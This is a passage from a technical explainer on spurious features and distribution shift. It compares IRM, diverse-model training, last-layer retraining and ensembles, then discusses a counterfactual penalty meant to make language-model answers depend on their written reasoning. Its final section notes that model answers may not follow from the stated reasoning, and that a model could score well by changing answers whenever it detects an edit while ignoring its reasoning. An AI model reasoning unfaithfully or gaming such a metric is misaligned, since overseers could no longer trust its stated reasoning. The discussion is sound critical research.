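Reddy and colleagues also compared methods on the feature sets that Nastl and Hardt had defined. The table shows accuracy in new environments:

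| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network, ordinary training | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |

Most of the gain comes from adding features to the strict causal set. For the first two methods, using all features instead of only the arguably causal ones makes little difference. IRM does much worse than ordinary training on every feature set.

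A recent study of hospital patients also found that a careful causal search loses little accuracy if it keeps enough features. In *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts* (2026), a model with all the features explained 76.1% of the variance in length of stay, compared with 74.5% for a model with 21 features chosen by a causal search. Three features that the search had selected across several groups of patients explained only 52%. These figures measure accuracy on familiar data, so they don't show whether a causal restriction protects against a shift in the data.

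Causal features do help when the shift is strong enough. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) gives a case study of smoking and lung cancer. The researchers used an observational study to train one model with all the features, including a collider (a variable that two others both affect), and a causal model without the collider. The model with all the features did slightly better on another observational study, but the causal model did better on a randomised trial. Randomisation breaks the links between smoking and its usual causes, so it is much closer to the interventions in the theory than a move from one hospital to another.

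### Remedies for underspecification

Like other penalties that compare environments, IRM's can't choose between models that fit all the training data perfectly, as in the two-feature example where $y=x_1=x_2$. Teney and colleagues instead train several models at once, and penalise pairs of models that respond to the same features:

$$\cos^2\bigl(\nabla_x f_1(x),\,\nabla_x f_2(x)\bigr)$$

The penalty is zero when the two models' gradients are perpendicular. A linear model's gradient is its weights, so a pair of models with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) has no penalty. Ordinary training often finds the weights (0.5, 0.5), but no model with weights perpendicular to these fits the data, so the penalty pushes the models away from them. Ross and colleagues' search, which trains one model after another, got stuck at those weights.

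Perpendicular gradients don't guarantee that either model is right. For example, the models with weights of 2 and −1 and weights of ⅓ and ⅔ have perpendicular gradients, and both fit the training data. Two image models could also have perpendicular gradients because they respond differently to meaningless pixel noise. Teney and colleagues therefore add a second penalty, which keeps each gradient close to the directions in which natural images vary.

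Learning these directions requires unlabelled data, ideally similar to the data the model will be used on. If a developer used only the training data from the two-feature example, the only direction of variation would be an equal change in both features. The second penalty would then push every model towards the same weights, 0.5 and 0.5, leaving no distinct models to choose between.

Someone also has to pick a model, and Teney and colleagues suggest choosing with a validation set from the new distribution, expert knowledge or a rule suited to the task. A single labelled case in which $x_1=1$, $x_2=-1$ and $y=1$ is enough to prefer weights of 1 and 0 to weights of 0 and 1. They report that on image collages, medical images and questions about photographs, the method found models that did better under distribution shift than models from ordinary training. Two related methods each train only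 two models to disagree on unlabelled data. Teney and colleagues argue that two are too few, because their collages contain four features that each predict the label.

This approach suits underspecification better than structural failure. On the coloured digits, a network that uses only shape is about ten percentage points less accurate in training than one that uses colour, so a developer who kept only the most accurate models would discard the shape network.

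Retraining only the last layer takes less computation than retraining the whole network. The developer keeps the features the network has learned and refits the final linear layer on a small labelled set in which the spurious feature is unrelated to the label. Suppose a network's last hidden layer computes $x_1$ and $x_2$ separately. Refitting on cases where the two are independent gives weights of 1 and 0. But if that layer computes only their average, the best refitted model still has an error of 0.5, because no final layer can separate the two features. The method therefore depends on the network having already learned the right feature separately from the spurious one.

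Ensembles, which average the predictions of several models, need no extra information. In the two-feature example, one model gives the first feature a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0, and the other does the reverse. Once the features become independent, averaging the two models' predictions gives an error of 0.5, while picking one model at random gives an average error of 1. An ensemble therefore protects against an unlucky choice of model but, like the averaged reward models, can't correct a mistake that all its members share.

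The remedies differ mainly in the information they need:

| Remedy | Extra information | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| IRM | Labelled data from several environments, and a way to choose the penalty's strength | The environments are too few or too similar |
| Counterfactual invariance | A record of the spurious feature, and the causal direction | The penalty does not match the causal structure |
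| Diverse models | Varied unlabelled data, and a way to choose a model | No candidate uses the right feature |
| Last-layer retraining | A small labelled set in which the spurious feature does not predict the label | The network has not learned the right feature |
| Stress tests | Edited or specially collected cases | Nobody suspects the spurious feature |
| Ensembles | None | All the models make the same mistake |
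| New training data | Labelled cases in which the competing features disagree | Such cases are too rare or costly |

A fair comparison would give each method the same extra information. A developer with a small labelled set from a new hospital could use it to choose IRM's penalty, choose among diverse models, retrain the last layer or add to the training data. In DomainBed, access to the test environment changed the result on the coloured digits from a tie to a lead of almost 12 points for IRM.

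### Causal penalties for language models

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, but the answer may not depend on what they wrote. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, added a penalty meant to create that dependence. During training, a second model edits one step of the reasoning, for example by changing a plus to a minus, and a checker confirms that the edit makes the reasoning invalid. If $T$ is the original reasoning, $T'$ the edited version, $X$ the question and $Y$ the answer, training minimises

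$$L_{\text{task}}-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(Y\mid T,X)\,\Vert\,p(Y\mid T',X)\bigr)$$

The second term rewards the model for giving different answers after the two versions of the reasoning. In Akter and colleagues' example, the reasoning contains "20 − 8 = 12" and the edit changes the minus to a plus. An ordinary model still answers 12, while the penalised model answers 28.

Their main measure is the share of correctly answered questions for which such an edit changes the answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the results were:

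| Training | Accuracy | Answers that change after an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 22.4% |
| Process reward model (rewards for correct steps) | 81.7% | 52.3% |
| Counterfactual penalty | 80.5% | 85.1% |

The improvement is large, but the measure is almost the same as the quantity that the penalty optimises, so it mostly confirms that training worked. Types of edit that the models had not seen in training changed 64–76% of answers, which is more useful evidence. Paraphrases and synonyms are another useful check because they should not change the answer, so a model that changed its answer after every edit would do badly.

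Still, the penalty rewards any change in the answer, not only the one that the edited step implies. A model could solve the unedited problem without using its written reasoning, give some other number when it detects a faulty step, and still score well on the main measure. The penalty also discourages a model from correcting mistakes, which users would often want it to do.

Akter and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-2-13B, which is far less capable than current models, and they describe their theory as guidance rather than a formal guarantee. Their experiments test whether answers follow from written reasoning, not whether models avoid spurious features when the data change. Veitch and colleagues tested the second question more directly, but they used BERT, an even older model, to sort text into a few categories. A stronger test of the counterfactual penalty would use kinds of edit that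 were absent from training and count how often the new answer is the one that follows from the edited step, such as 28 in the example.
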